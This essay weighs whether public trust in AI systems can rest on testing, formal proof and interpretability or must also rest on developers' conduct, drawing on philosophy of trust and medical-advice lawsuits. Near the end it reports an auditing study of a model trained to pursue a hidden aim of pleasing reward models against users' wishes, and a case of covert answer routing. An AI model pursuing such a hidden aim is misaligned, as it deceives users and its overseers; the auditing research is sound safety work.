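# Can trust in AI systems be secured by engineering alone, or must it rest on how developers behave?

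## What does it mean to trust an AI system, and who is being trusted?

Researchers in different fields mean different things by trust in artificial intelligence (AI). Computer scientists usually use the word for a set of measurable properties, such as robustness and privacy, while philosophers and sociologists use it for a relation between people that carries obligations. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues (2025) compare these usages in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* and argue that no single technical measure captures trust.

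People now ask AI systems about their health, money and work, often with no way to check the answers, so they need some other reason to think the answers are good. Some people think engineering can provide that reason. They propose testing the system, proving that it has certain properties, and using cryptography to confirm that the system in service is the one that passed. Others think these methods always leave something to take on trust from the developer, the organisation that trains the model and decides how to test, change and release it, so the developer's behaviour matters too.

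A person with a prescription might ask a chatbot whether she could manage on a lower dose. Questions like hers have already led to court cases. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reported that a family is suing OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, over the death of a user who took epilepsy medicine.

### Trust and reliance

Trust generally has three parts, as in the formula "A trusts B to do X", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes from the political theorist Russell Hardin. The third part is easy to forget. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, remarks that a sensible reply to "Do you trust fishmongers?" is "To do what?" She trusts a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. "Do you trust AI?" has no answer either, because it doesn't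 name a task. The patient might trust the chatbot to explain a word on the leaflet but not to set her dose. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, adds a fourth part, the goal that makes the act worth doing. Quoting a drug's standard dose helps a student prepare for an exam, but it may not help this patient at all.

Reliance is simpler than trust. It means acting on the expectation that something will work, without thinking that it owes us anything. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier (1986) distinguished the two by how we can react when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. People who trust, by contrast, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's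 *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* recounts a similar example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which it would be out of place to feel betrayed by a shelf that gives way under a vase. Chen, borrowing from Margaret Walker, draws the same distinction between expecting *that* a machine will work and expecting *of* a person that she will keep her word.

For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's good will. We may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poison off his shelves, and we may also trust him to want his customers unharmed. The profit motive would protect us just as well if he cared nothing for us, as long as poison was bad for business. Similarly, on her account, an AI developer that corrects dangerous medical answers only because lawsuits are expensive is reliable only while they stay expensive.

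Good will is the contested part of the theory. The main objections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are that we seem to trust strangers without presuming that they feel any good will toward us, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Some philosophers replace good will with moral integrity. Others drop the question of motive and treat trust as a judgement that the risk is low. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) defines trust similarly, as a willingness to delegate under uncertainty after someone has assessed and bounded the risk. Such a definition suits engineers, since a good test can lower an estimate of risk. Its critics object that it erases the distinction between trust and reliance. Most of the rival accounts agree that whoever trusts is open to harm and counts on the other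 party to be both able and willing to do what is expected.

Tropmann-Frick and colleagues argue that people rely on AI systems and trust the designers, developers and deployers behind them, though whether a machine could ever be a party to trust remains in dispute. A company is also a less obvious candidate for trust than a person. Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups at all, a doubt that Bennett (2023) tries to answer in *Trusting groups*. Karen Jones, another philosopher of trust, counts firms and government bodies among the things that have wills, and so among the things we can trust. Ordinary speech supports Jones's view, since people accuse companies of betraying them but don't say this of objects they merely rely on.

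### Trustworthiness and warranted trust

Trust is an attitude toward a person or thing, while trustworthiness is a property of that person or thing, and either can exist without the other. O'Neill therefore calls "more trust" a stupid aim, citing the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. She wants people to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to everyone else. If a poll shows that public confidence in AI has risen, that is not good news by itself, because a friendlier tone in the product could have caused the rise.

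A widely used account of what trustworthiness consists of comes from research on workplaces. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important to us, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". They then name the qualities that earn it:

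- Ability is skill within some specific domain. For the developer of the chatbot, it includes knowing how to build a model that handles drug interactions correctly.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Would the developer give up some revenue for the sake of this patient's health?
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. The evidence for it includes consistent past conduct, a match between words and deeds, and credible reports from others.

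Ability, benevolence and integrity each come in degrees, and each can vary while the others stay fixed. Mayer and colleagues describe a possible mentor who has great ability and known integrity but no attachment to a junior employee. The employee might still hesitate to confess a mistake to him, because he could use the information in a way that helps the company but hurts her. Predictability isn't enough for trust either. If a manager always punishes people who bring him bad news, employees can predict his reaction, but they won't trust him with bad news.

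The model describes one individual's trust in another inside an organisation, so applying it to the public's trust in a large company takes some care. But one of its predictions may still be relevant. It predicts that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because third parties can report on it, while benevolence becomes clear only through long dealings. Most members of the public never get past that early stage with an AI developer, so integrity may be the only one of the developer's motives that they can judge.

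*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adapts such ideas to machines. Its first condition is vulnerability, meaning the user must believe that something they don't want could happen. It also requires an explicit contract, a statement of the behaviour the user expects. "The model is correct" is a poor contract, because a model can be right only half the time and still make errors in a pattern that an explanation can reveal. Someone who knows the pattern can trust the model on the cases it handles well. Contracts also depend on context. A medical model may do well on cases like those in its training data but badly on cases with features that were rare there, such as a patient taking an unusual combination of drugs.

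Trust is *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness, its capacity to keep the contract, causes the trust, so that the trust would lapse if the capacity were missing. Suppose two patients believe a chatbot's answers about doses, and the answers are in fact good. One believes them because the chatbot writes with assurance. The other has read the results of a test on prescriptions like hers, and checks for new results. Only the second patient's trust is warranted, because only she would stop believing the chatbot if the model got worse. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, use a looser version, on which trust is warranted when it accurately reflects trustworthiness. The first patient's trust would also count, by luck. The causal version is harder to satisfy because it requires some way for the facts about the system to reach the person who depends on it.

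Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy if it can keep the contract, whatever anyone intended. Yet they defend the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer, so even their formal account of trust in machines places a duty on people.

### How a model is made and changed

A frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The developer chooses the data and how much computing power to use. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, and Duenser and Douglas point out that this makes unanticipated behaviour more likely than in other computer systems.

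Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Human raters or other models score its answers, often against the developer's guidelines, and the training favours the kinds of answers that score well. At this stage, someone at the developer decides whether a question about lowering a dose should get a figure, a warning or a referral to a pharmacist, or leaves this undecided. After training, the developer, or another company that has built its own product on the model, writes instructions that set out the assistant's role and limits. A conversation with a chatbot commonly opens with these instructions, which the user never sees.

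The product keeps changing after release, so a test result applies only to the version tested. The developer can retrain or replace the model, edit its hidden instructions, or adjust the filters that screen questions and answers, all without changing the product's name.

Most users of the leading commercial chatbots don't have their own copy of the model. It runs in data centres that the developer owns or rents, and users see only its output. They send their questions there, along with anything else they disclose, which can now include medical records. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) describes a part of ChatGPT dedicated to them. By contrast, anyone with the hardware can run a fixed copy of a model whose weights are openly published, and whoever runs it decides about any later changes.

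### Everyone behind one answer

The patient depends first on the model, whose answer has to be right for someone with her condition, not just for the average person who asks. She depends on the developer for the choices just described and for acting on reports that the model gives bad advice. She also depends on the people inside or outside the developer who checked the model, though she probably could not name any of them. They must have tested questions like hers on the version she is using and reported frankly what they found.

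A patient who follows a doctor's advice trusts the doctor's character, but also the licensing system, the profession and the courts. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* makes the general point that people rarely trust an individual in isolation, and that the surrounding institution is part of what they trust. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) similarly describes trust in AI as trust in a whole arrangement of institutions, professionals and mechanisms of accountability.

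Plaintiffs are still asking courts to decide what legal duties apply when chatbots give medical advice. One suit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to safeguard users who seek health advice, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Another alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). Patients may be wrong to assume that a chatbot's medical answers carry the same legal backing as a doctor's.

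She may also use the chatbot without trusting its developer. According to Duenser and Douglas, she might have confidence in the particular product or in the regulations the company has to follow, or she might have little choice. Baier had likewise noticed that people kept buying from food shops after a poisoning, though with suspicion.

### Two theses

The *engineering thesis* is that technical guarantees can give the public enough reason to trust an AI system, whoever the developer is. A technical guarantee is assurance that comes from tests, proofs, inspection or cryptography rather than from anyone's word. The *conduct thesis* is that some of the reason must come from how the developer behaves, for instance whether it keeps its promises and holds back a product it could profitably sell.

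To separate trust in an AI system from trust in its developer, we can imagine that a patient's chatbot and all the technical evidence about it stay the same, but its developer is replaced by one with a record of concealment. If a well-informed patient has no reason to become less confident in the chatbot, the engineering thesis is right about that use. If she does have a reason, part of her earlier confidence rested on the developer's conduct.

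The engineering thesis is hard to defend in practice if the evidence depends at any step on the developer's word, for example that the tested version is the one in service or that nobody trained the model to do well on the test. If outsiders can verify every such claim by technical means, the conduct thesis is hard to defend. It would also fail if developers' behaviour carried no information about how safe their systems are.

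Both sides can quote O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*. "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust" sums up the engineering programme, but she says it while arguing that all guarantees are incomplete. She asks whether the auditors who check accounts and the police who investigate crimes are themselves trustworthy. An engineer can reply that some guarantees are more complete than others and that a small enough gap may not matter. Mayer and colleagues give this reply some support, since they allow that people can cooperate without trust when strong controls leave them little to lose. If engineering could provide complete guarantees, Baier would probably say that the public had stopped trusting developers and started relying on machines. It is hard to see that as a loss, since few people want a personal bond with the manufacturer of a machine they rely on, such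 as a lift.

On a weaker view, the public needs both kinds of reason, in proportions that vary with the stakes. Someone who wants a synonym from a chatbot needs very little of either. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* lists the considerations that should set the level of control: the possible harm, the uncertainty around the action, how easily someone can reverse it, and how likely the institution is to notice a failure. Advice to cut an epilepsy drug raises serious concern about harm, and quite possibly about the other three as well. The weaker view is easy to agree with, but it has little content until its holders specify which proportions go with which stakes. One testable version is that published test results are enough where errors are minor and reversible, but that the public also needs evidence about the developer where an error could kill.

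## Can a machine be trustworthy, or only the people behind it?

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The group wanted people to be able to trust both the technology and the organisations that build and run it. Several philosophers objected to including the technology. If they are right, engineers can make an AI system reliable but never trustworthy, and we can trust only the people behind it. Otherwise, a well-built system might deserve trust whatever its developer is like.

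### Ryan's case for reliance only

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, accepts that AI can meet the conditions that most theories of trust share: confidence, competence and vulnerability. A patient can be confident in a system that looks for tumours, the system can be good at finding them, and she will suffer if it misses one. The theories differ over why the trusted party acts, and Ryan sorts them into three accounts:

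- On the rational account the motive doesn't matter. Trust is a prediction, which we make by weighing up the other party's record and our own likely gains and losses.
- On the affective account the trusted party acts out of good will, and the thought that someone is counting on them moves them to act. Baier's theory belongs here.
- On the normative account the trusted party acts because of a commitment to the person who trusts, and deserves blame for breaking it.

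AI can satisfy the rational account of trust, since people can predict what a system will do. It fails the affective account because it feels nothing. Programmers can make software imitate concern, but its decisions don't matter to it. It fails the normative account because it can't understand its obligations to others and it makes no sense to blame it.

Ryan then denies that the rational account describes trust at all. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears the law. The staff can predict his behaviour, so on the rational account they can trust him. Most of us would say that they can only rely on him. Ryan's argument therefore runs:

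1. Trust requires a party that could betray us, which means one that acts from good will or from a commitment it can answer for.
2. AI has no feelings, so it has no good will.
3. AI can't bear moral responsibility, so it has no commitment to answer for.
4. So we can rely on AI, but we can't trust it.

The employer is a good example because the staff can predict from his motives what he would do if the law changed. On Ryan's view, a tumour detector has no such hidden motives. Its good behaviour could still end, for example if the developer replaced the model or stopped maintaining it. So even if the employer example shows that motives matter, the motives that matter for the patient seem to be the developer's.

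Premise 3 is less secure than it looks. Ryan defends it partly by warning that if we deny it, a carmaker could blame a crash on the car's autonomy. That is a good reason to hold carmakers responsible, but it doesn't show that the machine isn't responsible as well. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake even when the employee is also to blame. Ryan's better argument is that AI doesn't understand its relationship to the person who depends on it. But the argument covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific or limited tasks, and a chatbot that can discuss both epilepsy and tax law isn't narrow in that sense. Such a chatbot can also explain fluently what a doctor owes a patient, though this doesn't show whether it could ever be bound by such an obligation.

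### Can a machine have obligations?

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think that theories like these are too centred on human beings. It makes sense to ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, they argue, and the answer could be yes or no even though the car has no will and no character. Their own argument is:

1. To be trustworthy at a task is to have a strong disposition to meet one's obligations in that task.
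2. Anything with a function is subject to norms about how it ought to work, and these norms are its obligations.
3. AI systems have functions.
4. So an AI system can be trustworthy, to the degree that it is disposed to work as it ought to.

A heart ought to beat at a certain rate because its function is to pump blood. Artefacts can get their functions in two ways. A *design function* comes from what the designer intended. An *etiological function* comes from a history of success. Knives, for example, have cut things, which benefited people and helps explain why there are still knives. When the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detecting system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works as designed, but it isn't trustworthy because such systems exist to find tumours.

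This lets Simion and Kelp explain the lists of virtues that companies and governments publish for AI, such as safety, fairness and explainability, usually without saying why each one belongs. On their account, a virtue belongs on the list for a given kind of system if the system's function requires it. A credit-scoring system ought to be explainable, because people need to know why they were refused a mortgage. A diagnostic system may not need to be explainable to patients, since few of them could follow the explanation.

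The weak point is the word "obligation". We say that a washing machine ought to spin, but we don't usually think it has an obligation to anyone to do so. In *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to their critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) respond with another of Katherine Hawley's examples. If a colleague brings spare sandwiches to work every day, you can predict that he will tomorrow, but you aren't entitled to expect it of him, because no norm requires it. Norms do apply to AI systems, so we are entitled to expect things of them, and in that sense perhaps they can betray us. But the same reasoning would imply that a washing machine can betray its owner. Kelp and Simion also appeal to ordinary speech, since people say they trust their own car and distrust the neighbour's old one. But the same people rarely accuse a car of betrayal, so ordinary speech is mixed evidence for their view.

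They also argue on practical grounds that we need a theory on which trusting an AI system can be rational. Some systems are better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and patients may refuse to rely on a system they don't trust. This is a reason to want their theory to be true, but not a reason to believe it. Ryan could also reply that evidence of reliability would help patients just as much.

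Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, raised a harder problem. The function of some systems, such as tumour detectors, is to represent the world correctly, while the function of YouTube's recommender is to keep people watching. If only the first kind of function creates obligations, the theory can't classify the recommender as trustworthy or untrustworthy. If both kinds do, a recommender that spreads conspiracy theories is perfectly trustworthy as long as people keep watching. Kelp and Simion accept the second result, but specify that the recommender is trustworthy *at keeping people watching*. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member, who can be counted on to kill when the boss orders it.

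The reply is consistent, but it makes the word "trustworthy" much less useful to the public. Someone who hears that a system is trustworthy wants to know whether it will serve her, and on this theory she learns only that it will serve its function. A chatbot's function is also harder to identify than a knife's. People may keep using a chatbot because it gives correct answers or because it gives pleasant ones, and the correct answer may be unpleasant to a frightened patient who wants to hear that a lower dose is fine. To identify the function, we would need to know what the developer rewarded in training and why the product succeeded.

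### The institutional model

Perhaps the choice between machine and people is too stark. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, suggests that we trust a whole network, and that it deserves our trust when its technology is reliable and its people are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some group unjustly even though everyone in it means well and every machine works. If they are right, whether a network deserves trust also depends on how its parts are arranged.

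In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, a 2024 conference paper, Purves, Sturm and Madock propose that if AI can be trustworthy at all, it is trustworthy in the way that an institution is. They want to avoid two problems with earlier theories. Some theories reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents, which makes "trustworthy AI" nonsense from the start. Others make room for AI by reducing trustworthiness to reliability, but then mere tools also count as trustworthy.

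Purves and Davis offer a model of institutional trustworthiness in *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. They begin with Karen Jones's view that a trustworthy person is competent and treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. A police force can be competent, but it may have no mind with which to treat anything as a reason. Purves and Davis therefore replace motive with design. On their account, an institution is responsive to the people who depend on it if someone has successfully designed its procedures and incentives so that its staff do what those people need.

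Purves and Davis's example is the Rampart scandal in Los Angeles, which implicated as many as 70 police officers in crimes that included stealing cocaine from evidence lockers and selling it. The police department's own inquiry found that supervision had been inadequate. On their account, the inadequate supervision would have made the department less trustworthy even if no officer had taken advantage of it.

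To be fully trustworthy, an institution must also give people adequate reason to believe that it is competent and responsive. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting a program that rated him likely to reoffend. Loomis couldn't examine the program's method because it was a trade secret. Discussing the case, Purves and Davis argue that this kind of secrecy makes a court less trustworthy even if the program treats everyone fairly, because defendants can't tell whether it does.

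Purves and colleagues apply this account to AI. They hold that a trustworthy system is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the decision, and comes with public evidence of both. They consider only decisions about whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a burden, such as a loan or a prison sentence. Anyone who wants to apply the account to chatbots, such as one a patient asks about her dose, has to extend it.

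It isn't clear that the model escapes the second pitfall. If the responsiveness comes from the staff, appeals and incentives around the software, the institution deserves the credit, and Ryan would agree. He discusses a passenger who resents an airline for poor service without resenting any crew member, and concludes that trust in a whole doesn't extend to each of its parts. If the responsiveness lies in the software alone, it is hard to see how it differs from reliability at picking out relevant facts. The model seems to work better as an account of the organisation than of the machine.

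Purves and Davis also treat people and institutions differently. They say that a teacher who marks fairly only because she fears being caught isn't fully trustworthy, but they count an institution as trustworthy when its incentives make its staff behave well. The best defence of this difference is probably that the institution set up those incentives to protect the people who depend on it. An AI company that behaves well only because it fears fines would then fall short in the same way as the teacher, while one that set up strong internal checks to protect its users would not.

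### Nissenbaum on surety

Helen Nissenbaum raised a different doubt in the early 2000s, when security experts were promising to create trust on the internet with passwords, encryption and surveillance. *Trustworthy humans and machines*, by Degli-Esposti and Arroyo, summarises her view that such measures produce, at best, surety, meaning safety and certainty, rather than trust. Perfect security would take away the other party's power to harm us, and with it any need for trust. In Nissenbaum's example, we might feel safe beside a violent psychopath in shackles, but we wouldn't say we trusted him.

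O'Neill makes much the same point about guarantees, but Nissenbaum also claimed that we learn whether someone is trustworthy by seeing what they do when they could get away with betraying us. If outsiders controlled a developer so tightly that it had no chance to misbehave, they would learn little about what it would do once the controls lapsed. That matters only if the controls might lapse, so the objection is strongest against security that is good but imperfect.

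She also noticed that security experts mostly worried about outsiders such as hackers, while respectable companies with legitimate access were tracking people and collecting their data. In AI, too, encryption can keep thieves away from a model's weights, but a developer that holds the keys can still change the model. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo similarly distinguish between dependable systems and trustworthy people. A dependable system applies a security policy correctly, but somebody has to write the policy, and users need that person to be competent, honest and well disposed towards them.

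### Misplaced responsibility and healthy distrust

Critics of the phrase "trustworthy AI" worry about its effects as well as its meaning. The title of Freiman's (2022) *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* comes from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group and then called its central idea "conceptual nonsense". Freiman argues that calling someone trustworthy implies that we can hold them to account. He worries that if we call a machine trustworthy, we may start to assign it responsibility that it can't bear, and the habits and laws that hold people accountable may weaken.

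This is a prediction about how people will behave, and Freiman supports it mainly with conceptual argument. Some evidence points against it. People have long called cars trustworthy while still holding carmakers responsible, and Freiman himself reports the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's point that companies building autonomous cars are held to account when accidents happen. The family in the epilepsy case is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT. Accountability is threatened more directly by the argument that nobody can fairly be blamed for a learning machine because nobody fully controls it. Ryan discusses and rejects this argument, but a company could use it without calling its product trustworthy.

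Freiman expects the phrase to survive its critics, and asks researchers to pay more attention to distrust. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) do this by imagining a system that estimates a person's risk of future illness. Independent agencies have certified that it meets every requirement, and a health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. Paaßen and colleagues argue that a customer could still be justified in distrusting it. The insurer gains if the system overestimates her risk, which gives her a reason for distrust even if the estimate is accurate. She has little insight into how the system works. She might also think that no machine should make such a decision.

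An engineer could address part of this. A good, up-to-date certificate would give the customer less reason to fear an inflated score, and better explanations would give her more insight. But she could also lose her cover because of an accurate score, and a better test wouldn't help with that. Whether we say that she distrusts the insurer and not the system, or that she trusts the score but objects to its use, she has a good reason to refuse that no certificate addresses. Paaßen and colleagues add that trust and distrust towards one system can coexist, so she could sensibly welcome the same score from her doctor.

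### Is it a dispute about a word?

We can test how much of the disagreement is verbal by dropping the word "trustworthy". Ryan could agree with Simion and Kelp that a tumour detector is accurate, that it feels nothing, and that a company made it and answers for it. Ryan would call it reliable where Simion and Kelp would call it trustworthy, but the patient would have the same reasons to use it. Purves and Davis invite anyone who thinks that institutions can't be trustworthy to call the property "quasi-trustworthiness" instead, since it matters just as much under that name.

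Even without the word "trust", the two sides would still disagree about whether it makes sense to resent a machine, and about whether a machine can owe something to a particular person or merely work well or badly. They also disagree about the practical effects of the word. Kelp and Simion think that saying AI can't be trusted could put patients off useful tools, while Ryan and Freiman think that saying it can be trusted could let companies escape blame. But for present systems, I think most of the dispute is about vocabulary.

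The answer could matter more if AI systems come to resemble persons. Ryan leaves general AI aside as speculative, and Song points out that the good-will theory excludes only AI without the right kind of agency, so future AI could still be trustworthy. A system that really cared about its users, and could answer for its promises, would undermine the second and third premises of Ryan's argument. The patient would then have to trust both the system and its developer, because the developer would have trained the system to care and could retrain it, whereas a hospital can't quickly change a doctor's character.

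Systems may also seem like persons long before they are. Paaßen and colleagues observe that car enthusiasts can still tell a car from a person, but that the difference is less clear with a machine that speaks our language. A developer that gives its chatbot a warm manner can win the kind of trust people give to friends, whether or not anything in the system deserves it.

### What follows for developers

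On all these views, people remain responsible for an AI system's purpose. Ryan concludes that the field should work on making organisations trustworthy. Kelp and Simion disagree with him about whether machines can be trustworthy, but they hold that moral norms govern whether and how we use a recommender that spreads conspiracy theories, and whether we modify it. Purves and Davis would look at the developer's internal checks and the evidence it gives the public.

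It doesn't follow that the public has to trust developers. We can hold a company responsible after an accident without having trusted it beforehand. A supporter of the engineering thesis could accept Ryan's whole argument, stop using the word "trust", and still say that technical guarantees give us enough reason to rely on the machine.

Whether trusting an AI system requires trusting its developer depends on how much control the developer keeps. Suppose a hospital runs a fixed copy of a tumour detector on its own computers, and independent researchers have tested it on patients like those the hospital treats. If a less honest company bought the developer, the patients would have little new reason to worry, unless the original developer had hidden something in the model. If the same company bought the developer of a chatbot, it could change the chatbot's answers that night, so users would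 have good reason to care who was in charge.

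## How much can engineering establish on its own?

When a developer can change its chatbot overnight, any earlier evidence about the chatbot can become outdated. Engineers who want to vouch for a chatbot therefore have to show both that a particular model behaves well and that this model is the one answering the user. Testing, formal proof and inspection of the model's workings help with the first task, while cryptography and special hardware help with the second.

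### Testing

The obvious way to find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about doses is to ask it a lot of questions about doses. If every answer is safe, how confident should we be about the next one? Suppose each answer is dangerous with probability p, and the trials are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of n safe answers in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, we rule out every value of p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies

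(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n trials produce no failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

A million trials without a failure put the failure rate below 3 in a million. But if people use the chatbot a billion times a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the test can't establish that. Testers would need three billion trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

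*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and concludes that its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. This is only probable because a car that failed exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Reaching 95% confidence that the rate is lower would take about three million miles without a failure.

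Testing gives useful assurance for little effort when errors are minor. It takes only 3,000 trials without an error to show that a chatbot gets fewer than one answer in a thousand wrong, and anyone with an account can run them or repeat someone else's. But showing that the error rate is below a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, and someone who knows the subject has to mark the answers. The result also holds only if the test questions resemble the ones users ask.

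Dalrymple and colleagues think the most capable systems need something stronger, and they compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a better theory of why bridges stand up, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every case, including cases that no tester thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build *guaranteed safe* AI from three components:

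- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. It has to say how uncertain it is.
- The *safety specification* states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a sound limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

One of their simpler applications is a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order, which provably can't make certain pathogens. The specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and the world model could describe how the machine turns commands into molecules. The verifier would then have to prove that no series of commands produces anything on the list. A more ambitious application is a medical adviser. Its world model would have to describe the human body, and its specification would have to define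 good treatment, which Dalrymple and colleagues admit is much harder to write down.

People are hard to model too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model can list what a person might do instead of predicting what she will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe whichever she chooses. They also show how to allow for errors in the world model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that the verifier has proved safe will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the plan has 1,000 steps, that is about 99.9%.

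The scheme suits the engineering thesis because it doesn't depend on who built the AI system or on anyone understanding how it works. The verifier can check the system's output and withhold anything it can't prove safe. The people who depend on the system don't have to trust whoever found the proof either. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines, short enough for people to read, can check one.

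Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and argue that only proof can guarantee safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. They say that even an AI system that nobody understands could be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Their claim is more modest than it sounds, because by a guarantee they mean that people have extremely high confidence that AGI is safe. Testing and careful training might well produce AGI that turns out to be safe, but they claim that only proof can produce that level of confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues, whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, relax this requirement by accepting a sound limit on the probability of failure.

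Some of the best-known proofs about neural networks concern an experimental system that warns aircraft of collisions. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the networks they checked never signal that the way is clear. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons and took a handful of numbers, such as speeds and angles, as input, whereas a chatbot has billions of weights and accepts any text.

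Proofs about ordinary software have come much further, largely because AI now writes them. They used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic worked with a company called Theorem on 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. For 239 of these tests, Anthropic's AI model Claude proved that the program would finish normally, with no crash or memory error. The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes and assume a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

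The proofs cover all of the more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs that are just 100 bytes long, which testing could never do. They also turned up errors that years of fuzzing had missed. A Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the number of errors in the hundreds and says that Claude prepared corrections for them. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. No person will read them or needs to, because a proof checker checks them.

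Other results support the same conclusion. The security firm Zellic used frontier models and human experts to prove how an entire Linux program behaves on x86 processors, which most desktop computers use. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that the proof covers the machine code itself, so it doesn't rely on an error-free compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code). In mathematics, Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort to write one.

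None of these proofs is about what a chatbot tells a patient, but engineers could now prove a good deal about the ordinary software around the chatbot, such as the filters that screen its answers and the servers that hold its keys.

### Inspection

Interpretability researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model's network that correspond to particular concepts, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's answers change as expected. Unlike testing, this kind of inspection could in principle show whether a model gives safe answers because it represents the danger to a patient or because it has recognised a test.

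In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic measured how well inspection and related methods could expose a hidden aim. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed the scoring models used in training would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. The three that could examine its weights and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not.

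The experiment was small, with only four teams and one model. The successful teams also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing responses from the model, so we can't credit their success to interpretability alone. Even so, the experiment suggests that access matters a great deal. Only the developer and the people it admits can inspect a closed model's weights, and everyone else learns of the findings second-hand.

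Inspecting a network may also help engineers prove how it will behave. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. They proved minimum levels of accuracy for these networks, and found that the better they understood how a network worked, the shorter they could make the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using interpretability to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that engineers can verify.

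### Proofs of inference

Even good evidence about a model is of little use to the patient if a different model answers her. She can't tell from the answer, since a cheaper model may write just as fluently. Companies sometimes change what they serve without saying so. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a case in which Anthropic had Claude Fable respond differently to certain questions about developing frontier models, in a way users couldn't see. After a public outcry, Anthropic made the change visible, and it now openly sends those questions to another model.

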